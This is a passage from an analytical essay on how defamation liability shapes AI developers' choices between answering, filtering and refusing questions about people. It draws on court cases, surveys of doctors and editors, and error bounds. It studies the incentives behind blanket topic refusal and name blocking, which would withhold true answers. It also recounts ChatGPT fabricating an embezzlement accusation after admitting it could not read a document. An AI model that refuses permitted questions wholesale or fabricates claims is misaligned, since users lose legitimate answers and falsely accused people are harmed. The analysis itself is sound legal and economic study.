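Higher damages make the paper more careful up to a point, after which it abruptly stops publishing. Just below the last cut-off, the paper publishes 70% of such tips, nearly all of them true. Just above it, the paper publishes none, not even the true ones, because the few remaining errors would cost more than it earns after paying the investigator.

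Bar-Gill and Hamdani prove that no single level of damages for false stories can lead publishers to make the right decisions about both checking and publishing. Publishers tend to check too little and to be too timid about what they print, and higher damages make them check more but also make them more timid. Where checking is worthwhile, Bar-Gill and Hamdani would set damages equal to the social benefit of a true story. Courts base awards on the harm done, so there is no particular reason to expect actual awards to fall in the range that leads publishers to check.

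So the optimists and the pessimists about liability could both be right, at different levels of expected liability. It also follows that a developer's response depends on how much good checking costs and how many errors it misses.

### A thousand questions about private people

Suppose that a company's chatbot receives 1,000 questions about private individuals. It answers 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and 30 of the wrong answers are defamatory. Each correct answer earns the company 5 cents (b), and each defamatory one has an expected legal cost of $5 (L). The other 270 wrong answers neither earn nor cost anything. These numbers are invented for illustration.

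The company could answer everything, refuse everything, or use a filter that withholds doubtful answers. Any such filter will also withhold some true answers. Both filters in the table withhold 20% of the true answers. One catches 90% of the errors and the other 70%, and each catches defamatory errors at the same rate as other errors.

| Policy | True answers given | Defamatory answers given | Net result |
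|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 700 | 30 | −$115 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Filter catching 90% of errors | 560 | 3 | $13 |
| Filter catching 70% of errors | 560 | 9 | −$17 |

Answering is profitable with the better filter but not with the weaker one, so a company that had only the weaker one would do better to refuse. A filter has to catch just over 81% of the defamatory errors for answering to break even. The $13 doesn't include the cost of the filter, and if checking costs more than 1.3 cents per question, refusing everything is again the better choice.

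With the better filter, the company's best policy changes with L in the same order as the newspaper's. Below about 26 cents, it should answer everything. Between 26 cents and $9.33 it should use the filter, and above that it should refuse. With the weaker filter, refusal becomes the best policy at $3.11. A worse filter therefore shrinks the range in which liability produces care, mostly by making silence attractive sooner. (The threshold formula for single answers doesn't show this, because it assumes that the company knows each answer's chance of being right.)

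Henderson and colleagues also predict a model that only praises people, which would do even better on these numbers. Suppose that 40 of the 700 true answers are damaging, such as reports of real convictions. A company that withheld every damaging statement, true or false, would still give 660 true answers, earn $33 and owe nothing. Its filter would only have to detect whether a statement is damaging, not whether it is true, and the words alone are usually enough for that. Even if the filter missed one damaging statement in ten, the company would keep about $18, more than it earns with the better of the two error filters.

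That makes a complete refusal to discuss people seem less likely, because a developer that can recognize accusations has little reason to withhold somebody's job title. But a model that withholds every accusation is still refusing by topic, since it declines whether or not it knows the answer. A user who asked about the fraudulent roofer would get the roofer's address and opening hours, but nothing about the fraud.

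### Blocking only the people who complain

A company that is liable only for falsehoods it knew about has an even cheaper option, which is to let its model answer questions about everyone, wait for complaints, and block the names of those who complain. Henderson and colleagues, like Volokh, think a company may be liable if it ignores a particular falsehood it knows about. They add that knowing its software makes false statements in general may not be enough to make it liable.

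If the 1,000 questions in the example concern 1,000 different people and all 30 of those defamed complain, blocking their names costs the company at most $1.50 in earnings per thousand questions. The company keeps at least $33.50 if the falsehoods before each complaint cost it nothing.

Correcting the answer would serve the complainant better than blocking the name. But a chatbot writes each reply anew, so there is often nothing to take down, as Henderson and colleagues observe. Retraining may make the falsehood less likely to recur without ruling it out. A name filter is a rule outside the model that stops any output containing a given name. It is crude but dependable, and OpenAI has used such filters in ChatGPT.

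Blocking output after someone complains doesn't protect people from falsehoods they haven't heard about. It also gives anyone with something to hide a reason to complain. Copyright holders and others have abused notice-and-takedown systems, and Henderson and colleagues warn that people could use unsupported allegations of defamation to remove true statements.

A policy of blocking only complainants is riskier for the company when the claimant is a private individual, because a jury deciding on negligence might consider it careless to wait for complaints. The company's incentive to adopt the policy is therefore clearest when the claimant is a public figure.

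Economic models of AI liability don't necessarily include any of these options. In De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a professional such as a doctor or lawyer decides whether to use an AI system and whether to check its advice. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in accuracy. In some cases, it also makes professionals less willing to use the system, because they expect to check its advice less and fear for their reputations if it goes wrong. But the developer in this model chooses only a price and a level of accuracy, and the system always gives a recommendation. The result supports the view that liability encourages developers to take care, but it can't show whether a developer would prefer to refuse.

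### What doctors do when they fear lawsuits

Doctors who fear malpractice suits have long faced a similar choice between ordering another scan and turning the patient away. Researchers call both responses "defensive medicine". Extra tests, procedures and referrals are "assurance behavior", and turning patients away is "avoidance behavior", which Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* describes as doctors' efforts to distance themselves from sources of legal risk.

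In the best-known survey, Studdert and colleagues questioned 824 Pennsylvania doctors in 2003, after several large insurers had left the state and premiums had risen sharply. The doctors worked in six specialties that are often sued, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. Fox News' *Doctors malpractice fears hurt health care* reports that 92% had ordered tests, procedures or referrals defensively. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), 42% had restricted their practice since 2000 because of liability. They had given up procedures prone to complications, or avoided patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue. Some radiologists had stopped reading mammograms.

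*Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* (Nahed, Babu and colleagues, 2012) found a similar gap between extra care and avoidance among American neurosurgeons. The gap was wider in a survey of medical students and residents in Chicago, cited in *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*. Outside the United States, avoidance is sometimes about as common as extra care, or slightly more so, as in *Health Transformation Project and Defensive Medicine Practice among Neurosurgeons in Turkey*, *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*, and an Egyptian survey, *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*.

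| Respondents | Extra care | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 824 doctors in six specialties | 92% (tests, procedures or referrals) | 42% (restricted practice) |
| United States, 1,028 neurosurgeons | 72% (imaging) | 45% (dropped high-risk procedures) |
| Chicago, medical residents | 96% (extra measures) | 43% (withheld services or avoided patients) |
| Turkey, neurosurgeons | 61% (imaging) | 63% (avoided high-risk procedures) |
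| Ethiopia, surgeons | 52% (unneeded tests) | 60% (avoided high-risk procedures) |
| Egypt, 340 doctors | 80% (unneeded investigations) | 82% (avoided high-risk procedures) |

The surveys asked different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Most also count a doctor who avoided one procedure the same as one who avoids many. Most of the Ethiopian surgeons who avoided high-risk procedures said they did so rarely. Only 31% of the American neurosurgeons replied, and Nahed and colleagues acknowledge that those most worried about lawsuits may have been the most likely to reply.

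The Turkish survey suggests why some doctors prefer avoidance. Most respondents considered their insurance premiums a minimal burden, but about 90% did not believe courts could distinguish malpractice from complications. A doctor who expects a court to blame any bad outcome gains little legal protection from being careful. The survey did not test whether this belief caused the avoidance. But developers could easily reach the same view of juries, and Volokh expects juries to misjudge what a safer model design could have achieved.

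### What doctors did when the law changed

Surveys rely on what doctors report about themselves, but other studies examine what happened after American states made malpractice suits less rewarding, often by capping payments for pain and suffering. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 such pieces of evidence. Caps generally reduced the quantity of services without making patients worse off, which suggests that doctors had been providing some of those services for legal protection. Caps also increased the number of doctors.

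The increase in doctors is evidence that liability affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. One study covered by Pew Charitable Trusts found that, between 1985 and 2001, the number of doctors grew 3.3% more in states that adopted reforms. Most of the difference came from older doctors delaying retirement and new doctors starting to practice there, and little from doctors moving between states, so liability had apparently been keeping some people out of medicine altogether.

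In surveys, American doctors admit to ordering unneeded diagnostic tests more often than to any other kind of defensive medicine, yet the state reforms had no consistent effect on such testing. The evidence is clearer from military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that doctors there ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for those patients.

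*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between liability risk and the quality of care. Liability risk was not associated with avoidable hospital admissions, for example. Doctors seem to have taken extra precautions that would look good in court but often made little difference to patients. Henderson and colleagues expect something similar under a negligence rule for AI, which might lead companies to add more warnings about errors instead of reducing the errors.

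*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, cautions that doctors tend to know the law poorly and respond little to real differences in their exposure, so a study that compares states with different laws may miss effects that a better-informed group would show. It also argues that pooling subtle legal changes with other measures of liability may have hidden some effects. AI companies employ lawyers to work out their exposure, so they may respond to the actual law more than doctors do.

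Doctors under legal pressure mostly kept practicing, but they added checks and dropped some of the riskiest patients and procedures. By analogy, a developer would add checks to answers of every kind and have its models refuse a few kinds of question, such as whether a private individual has a criminal record. The medical evidence gives little support to the prediction that developers would stop their models from discussing people altogether.

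But there are reasons to expect more avoidance from developers than from doctors. American doctors can often bill for a defensive scan, whereas a developer usually has to absorb the cost of extra checks. A surgeon loses a large fee by turning down an operation, but a developer whose chatbot declines a question loses only a few cents, or nothing if the user has already paid for the month. A developer can also refuse millions of questions with a single change, while a surgeon has to turn down patients one at a time.

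### Newspapers and the chilling effect

Newspaper editors are a closer comparison, since they face the same kind of lawsuit. In early 1986, Renas, Hartmann and Walker, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, wrote to the managing editors of all 1,688 American daily newspapers in an industry directory. They described four items about public officials, such as a report of a council meeting at which a citizen called the mayor a slumlord. Editors rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to publish each item under actual malice, negligence and strict liability.

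Depending on the item, 23% to 34% of editors were less willing to publish under negligence than under actual malice. Under strict liability, the figure was 36% to 50%. The largest effect was on the report about the mayor, even though it quoted the meeting accurately and the reporter had confirmed that some of the mayor's properties had violated the housing code. This fits Brennan's description of the chilling effect, in which a paper is reluctant to print something it has good grounds to believe.

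These figures probably overstate the effect, because even a one-point drop counts as chilling. Only 206 editors, 12% of those contacted, gave usable answers, and the questions were hypothetical. Renas and colleagues point out that the bias could go either way, since some editors may have exaggerated their fear of lawsuits and others may have denied it out of pride.

For three of the four items, the change in the law shifted ratings most among editors who were initially unsure whether to publish, and less among those strongly in favor. This is somewhat encouraging for calibrated abstention, because it suggests that liability mainly discourages publication in doubtful cases. But the editors were judging newsworthiness, fairness and legal risk together, so their doubt was not necessarily about whether the story was true.

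Liability may even encourage some speech. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, describe a "warming effect", in which the threat of a lawsuit makes statements more credible, which may increase their quality and quantity. If users knew that a chatbot company had to pay damages for false accusations, they might trust its answers about people more and ask more such questions. That would raise b, giving the company a reason to keep answering. The effect depends on users knowing about the liability and on the company making few enough errors to deserve their trust.

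### Does refusing cost too many customers?

One objection is that people won't use a chatbot that refuses to discuss people. The 1,000-question example sets the value of refusing everything at zero, but a refusal that annoys a user may cost the company future business. Suppose that each withheld answer, whatever the reason, costs the company an extra c in lost customers. Refusing everything then costs 1,000c, while the weaker filter, which withholds 350 answers, costs $17 plus 350c. If c is more than about 2.6 cents, even the weaker filter is better than refusing everything.

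The newspaper survey offers some support for this reply. Editors were less likely to be chilled by a stricter law if their papers had local competitors or sold many copies on the street, where a paper needs a striking front page to attract buyers. Chatbot companies also compete hard for users, and a user refused by one can ask another within seconds. Competition helps less if every company faces the same liability and they all refuse the same questions.

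How much a company loses by refusing to discuss someone depends on the product and the person. People use search engines to look up doctors, contractors and employers, often just before spending money. If a search company's AI summaries left out every person and business, they would lose much of their usefulness, although the company could still show ordinary links. A chatbot that people use mainly for writing and coding would lose much less.

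Users often ask about famous people and would not accept a chatbot that could not discuss the president. Public figures also have to prove actual malice, so L is usually lower for them. Few users ask about any one obscure private individual, but the model is more likely to be wrong about that person, and the person can win a lawsuit more easily. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest for obscure private individuals, where users are least likely to notice a refusal.

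## The case that the legal penalty is too weak to change either

Both previous arguments depend on the assumption that a false accusation costs a company more than the answer earns. If it costs less, the company has no legal reason to make its model abstain or to stop it from discussing people. It can warn users that the model makes mistakes and change nothing else.

Court results so far mostly support this third view. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 (*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？*, 2026) followed up on five disputes over false accusations by AI and found no damages awarded in any of them as of 15 November 2026. Only one had reached a judgment, which OpenAI won.

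### A court filing that ChatGPT could not open

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recounts his exchange with ChatGPT. Riehl pasted in parts of the filing, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money.

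The filing contained no such accusation. ChatGPT had also falsely described Walters as the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked for news coverage of the case, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, well before the foundation sued.

Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the accusation suspicious. He established within about an hour and a half that it was false and never published it, the ABA Journal reports. Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court at first let the case proceed without explaining why, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a paper by the law firm Haynes Boone. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

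One was that ChatGPT's output did not state a fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists the facts Cason relied on: OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not access the internet and had a knowledge cut-off date, and Riehl admitted knowing that the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact.

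Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. Cason, quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for any error however much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered no evidence.

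As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the actual malice standard. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that he argued OpenAI's constant warnings proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods. Cason wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, but there was none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this.

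The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages, which courts award without proof of harm, because those also required actual malice.

### Admitting ignorance and then guessing

ChatGPT at first correctly told Riehl that it could not read the linked document. When he persisted, it guessed. Cason counted the earlier admission among the warnings that made the guess harmless. By that reasoning, a developer whose model admits ignorance and then makes something up faces about the same legal risk as one whose model stops at the admission, and the first developer's users at least get an answer. That gives developers very little reason to teach a model to stop.

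A general disclaimer does even less to discourage guessing, because the same words appear under every answer, whether the model is 99% sure or 9% sure. If the disclaimer reduces the legal penalty for an error, it does so for careful answers and guesses alike.

How far *Walters* protects other companies depends on how much the decision relied on the disclaimers. Benesch, a law firm, reads it broadly, as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's statements as fact. If that reading is right, lawsuits of this kind are finished, according to Eric Goldman's blog. But Riehl was an unusual reader because he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had inside knowledge of the foundation, and had seen the replies contradict one another. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has none of those advantages. The decision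 also comes from a trial court in a single Georgia county, so courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

The ruling on fault may matter more in the long run. The American Enterprise Institute's article supports it, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots produce. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI won partly by showing how hard it had tried. But a company earns this protection through general effort, so once its precautions match those of its competitors, one more false accusation costs it only the legal fees. Eric Goldman's blog adds that OpenAI is big enough to effectively set the industry standard by which a court will judge it. If the leading developers all built models that abstained when unsure, a court might come to expect it of everyone, but *Walters* gives no developer a reason to do it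 first.

### What nine lawsuits cost per falsehood

In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh counts nine libel claims over AI output filed in American courts. Even the claims that fail are expensive to defend. At least six lawyers from three firms worked for OpenAI on *Walters*, which OpenAI won.

Suppose that each of the nine cases costs the defendant $2 million, an invented figure, for a total of $18 million. If AI products made 360 million defamatory statements over the same period, the average cost would be 5 cents per statement, the same amount a company earns from an answer in the earlier examples. That many statements may be plausible. At Schneier and Sanders's estimate of 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, which is probably too high, Google alone would reach 360 million in under nine months if one error in a thousand defamed somebody. At 5 cents per statement, every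 guess is profitable for the company if users don't notice errors.

A single large verdict would change this. If Wolf River Electric won $100 million from Google, the total would rise to $118 million and L to about 33 cents. An answer that might defame somebody would then be worth giving only if the model's confidence in it was at least about 85%.

Wolf River's case, however, has hardly progressed. A federal judge returned it to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had applied too late to move it to federal court, and no later ruling was found on whether the AI summary was defamatory. Wolf River is a much stronger claimant than Walters because it can point to cancelled contracts. In a letter served with the lawsuit, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

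Few victims have anything like that. Most people never learn what a chatbot told somebody else about them. In Jotwell, the torts scholar John Goldberg compares two private individuals. One can prove that an employer rejected their job application after a chatbot falsely said they had committed a crime, and seems to have a strong claim. The other hears from a friend that a certain question produces a defamatory answer about them, but does not know which neighbors or colleagues, if any, have asked it. Goldberg expects the second to struggle even if the company was plainly at fault, because courts now want specific proof of harm. A prominent disclaimer would make things worse because it may leave judges and jurors doubting that anybody relied on the answer, though it does not defeat the claim outright.

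English law poses a similar obstacle. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for Inforrm, notes that a claimant must show serious harm to reputation under the Defamation Act 2013, which is difficult when a chatbot gives each user a different answer and only one person saw the false one. Cost also deters claimants, such as Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He gave up in 2024, mainly because of the expense.

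### Breathing space for hallucinations

Some scholars think the law should be lenient, at least at first. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that hallucinations are unavoidable and occasionally even desirable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them as it does for some human mistakes. In exchange, developers would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and how much harm they can do, and keep records of searches for a limited time. A developer that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop. A user who carelessly passed on a hallucinated accusation would be treated like an incompetent journalist.

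The record-keeping duty would help Goldberg's second claimant, who could use the logs to find out how many people had asked the question and what they read. This would raise the chance that a company pays for a falsehood it knew about. But treating developers as distributors would leave L at about zero until somebody complained, as would the James Madison Institute's proposal. A developer could probably satisfy the duty to warn with general statistics. A warning attached only to doubtful answers would be far more useful, but it would require the same ability to recognize doubt as calibrated abstention.

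Lidsky's opinion may carry more weight than most because, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025), she is one of the two lead drafters of the American Law Institute's new Restatement on defamation. A preliminary draft from 2023, which Goldberg cites, would replace presumed damages with a nominal sum for claimants who cannot show specific harm to their reputation, and few people would sue a chatbot company for that amount.

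### Why a disclaimer may not work

Volokh argues, for two reasons, that a disclaimer does not by itself defeat a libel claim. First, a user who accepts the terms of service may give up their own right to sue, but the person accused has not agreed to those terms. Second, an accusation is still a statement of fact when it comes with a warning. A newspaper that called John Smith a child molester could not escape liability by adding that its report might be inaccurate, and a general warning on the front page would protect it even less. Under the Restatement, people who repeat a libel are liable even if they say they do not believe it.

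Some courts let the press report a responsible organization's serious charges against a public figure, and people may sometimes pass on a rumor to a friend it concerns. Volokh argues that these exceptions to liability would be unnecessary if "this may be wrong" were a defense. Labelling the output as fiction might protect a company, but its product would then be much less valuable than an assistant that answers questions.

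Warnings may also become less effective as models improve. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes a remark in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. Tedone makes the same point about *Walters*, whose assumption that readers are wary suited ChatGPT in 2023 but will be harder to defend when people use chatbots for most of their work.

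The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers what Volokh thinks is perhaps the best argument for immunity, that an AI answer is only a useful first stab at research. The law already protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, because officials are expected to investigate before acting. A similar privilege for chatbots would directly reward guessing. Volokh decides against the privilege because, as Goldberg's review explains, people often don't investigate further after a chatbot gives them an answer.

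Goldberg agrees with most of this but still expects companies to pay little. The mere prospect of liability for internet providers in 1995 was enough to get Congress to pass Section 230, and he thinks a few expensive judgments could produce a similar law for AI. He thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much, which is Volokh's worry.

### Blocking a falsehood after a complaint

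Volokh's own proposal starts with a complaint and doesn't require retraining the model. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of a man called R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution, with quotations attributed to real publications. If R.R. writes to the company, an employee can check whether the quotations exist. The company then adds the accusation to a table of statements its software must not output, and a program checks each reply against the table before the user sees it.

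Volokh admits that such a filter will block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some versions of the accusation that use different words. But the company would only have to take reasonable steps, and Volokh sees no reason to assume that a company whose model can pass the bar exam cannot detect a name next to a mention of an embezzlement conviction. Volokh cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) as precedent for treating an ignored complaint as actual malice. In that case, nobody at the newspaper listened to available tapes that might have cleared a man. Volokh would not expect the company to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and the two sides dispute the facts.

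For the question of abstention, the important part is that Volokh thinks blocking would be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation, as well as being necessary. A company could meet this standard with a clerk, a table and a filter, while the model went on guessing about everybody else. (Volokh's negligent-design theory asks for more, but claimants have yet to win with it.)

### Twenty-two accusations after two letters

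An American court has let a claim based partly on notice go forward. Robby Starbuck, a conservative filmmaker and activist who had settled a similar dispute with Meta, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

Starbuck first complained in a public post in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. The statements describe him as a rapist, a stalker with a fictitious ex-wife, a participant in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and a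 man who pleaded guilty after shooting somebody in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams found it little help at this stage. Cason had decided *Walters* after seeing the evidence, including which warnings Riehl received, whereas no disclaimer was yet in the record in Delaware. Delaware law also does not require that anyone believed the statement. Nobody had warned OpenAI about Walters, while Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same accusations and reached the people responsible, and that those people had done nothing. If so, that would be evidence of actual malice.

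Delaware requires a claimant to show only that success is possible at this stage, so the decision shows less about who will win than the headlines suggested. Adams has not seen the letters. Two of Starbuck's main allegations rest on the chatbot's own supposed statements that its makers had designed it to damage him and that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots don't ordinarily have access to records of that kind, and the figure may well be another hallucination. Starbuck will also need witnesses. He describes two people who approached him about the accusations, and his lawyer conceded that they would eventually have to be named and questioned.

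Still, the ruling raises L, because Google now has to pay for the exchange of evidence, and other claimants can use the same court. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Volokh's table has trouble with accusations this varied, because a filter that blocks the Capitol riot story won't block a false story about a shooting that the model invents later. If a general complaint counts as notice of everything false that the model later outputs about a person, the company's simplest protection is to block the person's name.

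### The Munich injunction

German courts have gone further. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Two publishers had found that searching for their name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. PPC Land, a marketing news site, sets out the court's written reasons.

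Under German law, search engines had long been liable only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation, because they merely pointed to what others had written. The Munich judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. It answers the question in its own words and under its own headings. In this case it connected the publishers to firms, a connection that none of the linked pages made, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers. The judges reasoned that if Google were not responsible for the claim, nobody would be, since the websites had never made it.

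Google replied that users know to be careful with AI and can check the links. The court applied a press-law rule that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value. It added that an overview would not be much use if people had to verify it every time. If the court in *Walters* had reasoned the same way, it would have decided the first ground in Walters's favor.

The judgment is an interim injunction and awards no damages. Google must not repeat the statements the court listed, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The list covers the scam accusation, the link to the dubious firms, and claims about phone calls that never took place, paid content that stayed locked, and a company nobody could reach. The court rejected two other requests, one because the sentence did not appear in either overview, and the other because the court considered the accusation, concerning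 a debt collection agency, too minor to require Google to prove it.

For the more damaging claims, Google did have the burden of proof, and customer reviews were not enough to meet it. This strengthens the chilling effect, because a developer can now lose a case for lack of evidence even when its model is right about a dishonest company.

The court's reasoning also affects what Google is likely to build. Google said that a revision to its machine learning had already removed the texts, but the court was not satisfied, because the same algorithms might produce the statements again. An improved model is therefore a weaker defense than a hard filter, which at least makes repetition unlikely. The court also thought Google could have checked the overview against its sources. That would have caught this error, but applying the same check to every overview could block many correct answers. The Decoder's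 *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct but that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. A filter that showed only what the links supported would withhold about 51 of every 91 correct answers, unless Google also got better at choosing links.

The publishers had notified Google before they sued, and a similar summary appeared eight days later. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a company is liable before it receives a complaint. Google told The Decoder in June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final.

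Other German courts have reached similar results on different legal grounds. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, regards this as convergence. In September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the German protection for reputation, to something a chatbot had made up. The same month a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could break competition law, but the surgeon who sued lost because the overview was not false. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That appeal is the most likely source of a rule that binds the other courts.

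### False statements that are not about people

Companies can also be liable for false statements that defame nobody. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the man C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

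The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a business carelessly gives false information to someone who is entitled to rely on it and loses money by doing so. The person misled doesn't have to complain first, and the false information can be about any subject, so this comes closer to a general penalty for errors than anything in defamation law. But the damages are low, and the airline pays them, not necessarily the model's developer. An airline can also avoid the risk by having its chatbot only quote the policy or link to it. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about another company's fares would have a harder time showing that they were entitled to rely on the answer.

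The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, without proof of fault, but it does not cover damage to reputation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy as grounds for a claim. The preamble also states that information is not a product, so even someone made ill by a false accusation would have to argue that the software was defective, not merely the text.

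European developers could therefore have a stronger reason to be careful about drug doses than the American cases give them, but no new reason to be careful about what their models say about people. Defamation claims would continue under national law.

### What companies are paying for

None of these decisions penalizes every false statement about a person. The table shows what each one does penalize and the cheapest way a company could respond.

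| Decision | What costs the company money | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | Legal fees only, if it warns users and takes the usual care | Keep the warnings |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware, undecided) | Possibly, errors about a person after that person complains | Block the person's name |
| Munich injunction (interim) | Repeating a listed statement | Block the statement, or drop summaries for that name |
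| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia) | Any careless error that costs a customer money | Quote the policy or link to it |

*Wolf River* could produce a result that the other cases have not. The company is suing over customers it lost before it read the summary, and if it wins on negligence, developers will owe damages for errors that nobody had reported. Both the optimists and the pessimists have this kind of liability in mind, but no American court has yet imposed it on an AI company.

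If one does, the law alone won't determine how developers respond. A large penalty for first errors leads to calibrated abstention only if a model can identify which of its claims about people are likely to be false. If it can't, refusing is the better choice by the earlier arithmetic. A model with this ability may not use it, so the outcome also depends on whether penalizing wrong answers makes models withhold just the doubtful answers, all answers, or none. Experiments can test both the ability and the effect of the penalty. The remaining disagreement is about what companies change in response to complaints, which several have already had to decide.

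## Can a model tell which of its claims about people are false?

A sign that an answer about a person is false could be internal to the model, such as a low probability for an invented birthday, or external, such as a web page that contradicts the answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Facts about people are hard for a model to learn because they follow few patterns and most rarely appear in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

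Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from the singleton rate. For birthdays, this is the share of birthday statements in the training text that concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If the rate is 20%, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five birthday statements is about someone the text mentions only once, then about one in five further statements from the same source would be about someone the text never mentioned. The model has no information about those people, so it guesses. The rate doesn't measure errors on the facts the model saw once, since a model could memorize all of those.

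The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration term from the earlier bound. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With 1 million examples, it guarantees only about 8%, so the guaranteed error rate is close to 20% only when the training text is very large.

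The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. Other departures from the assumptions would reduce errors. For example, a surname is often a clue to nationality, and a chatbot whose users mostly ask about celebrities should make fewer errors.

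The bound is no use for some of the questions that matter most in defamation. "Has she been convicted of fraud?" has only one wrong answer, so m is 1, the second term is 2, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is below zero. The bound is more useful for a question like "What is she known for?", which has many wrong answers, because the second term is then small and barely lowers the bound.

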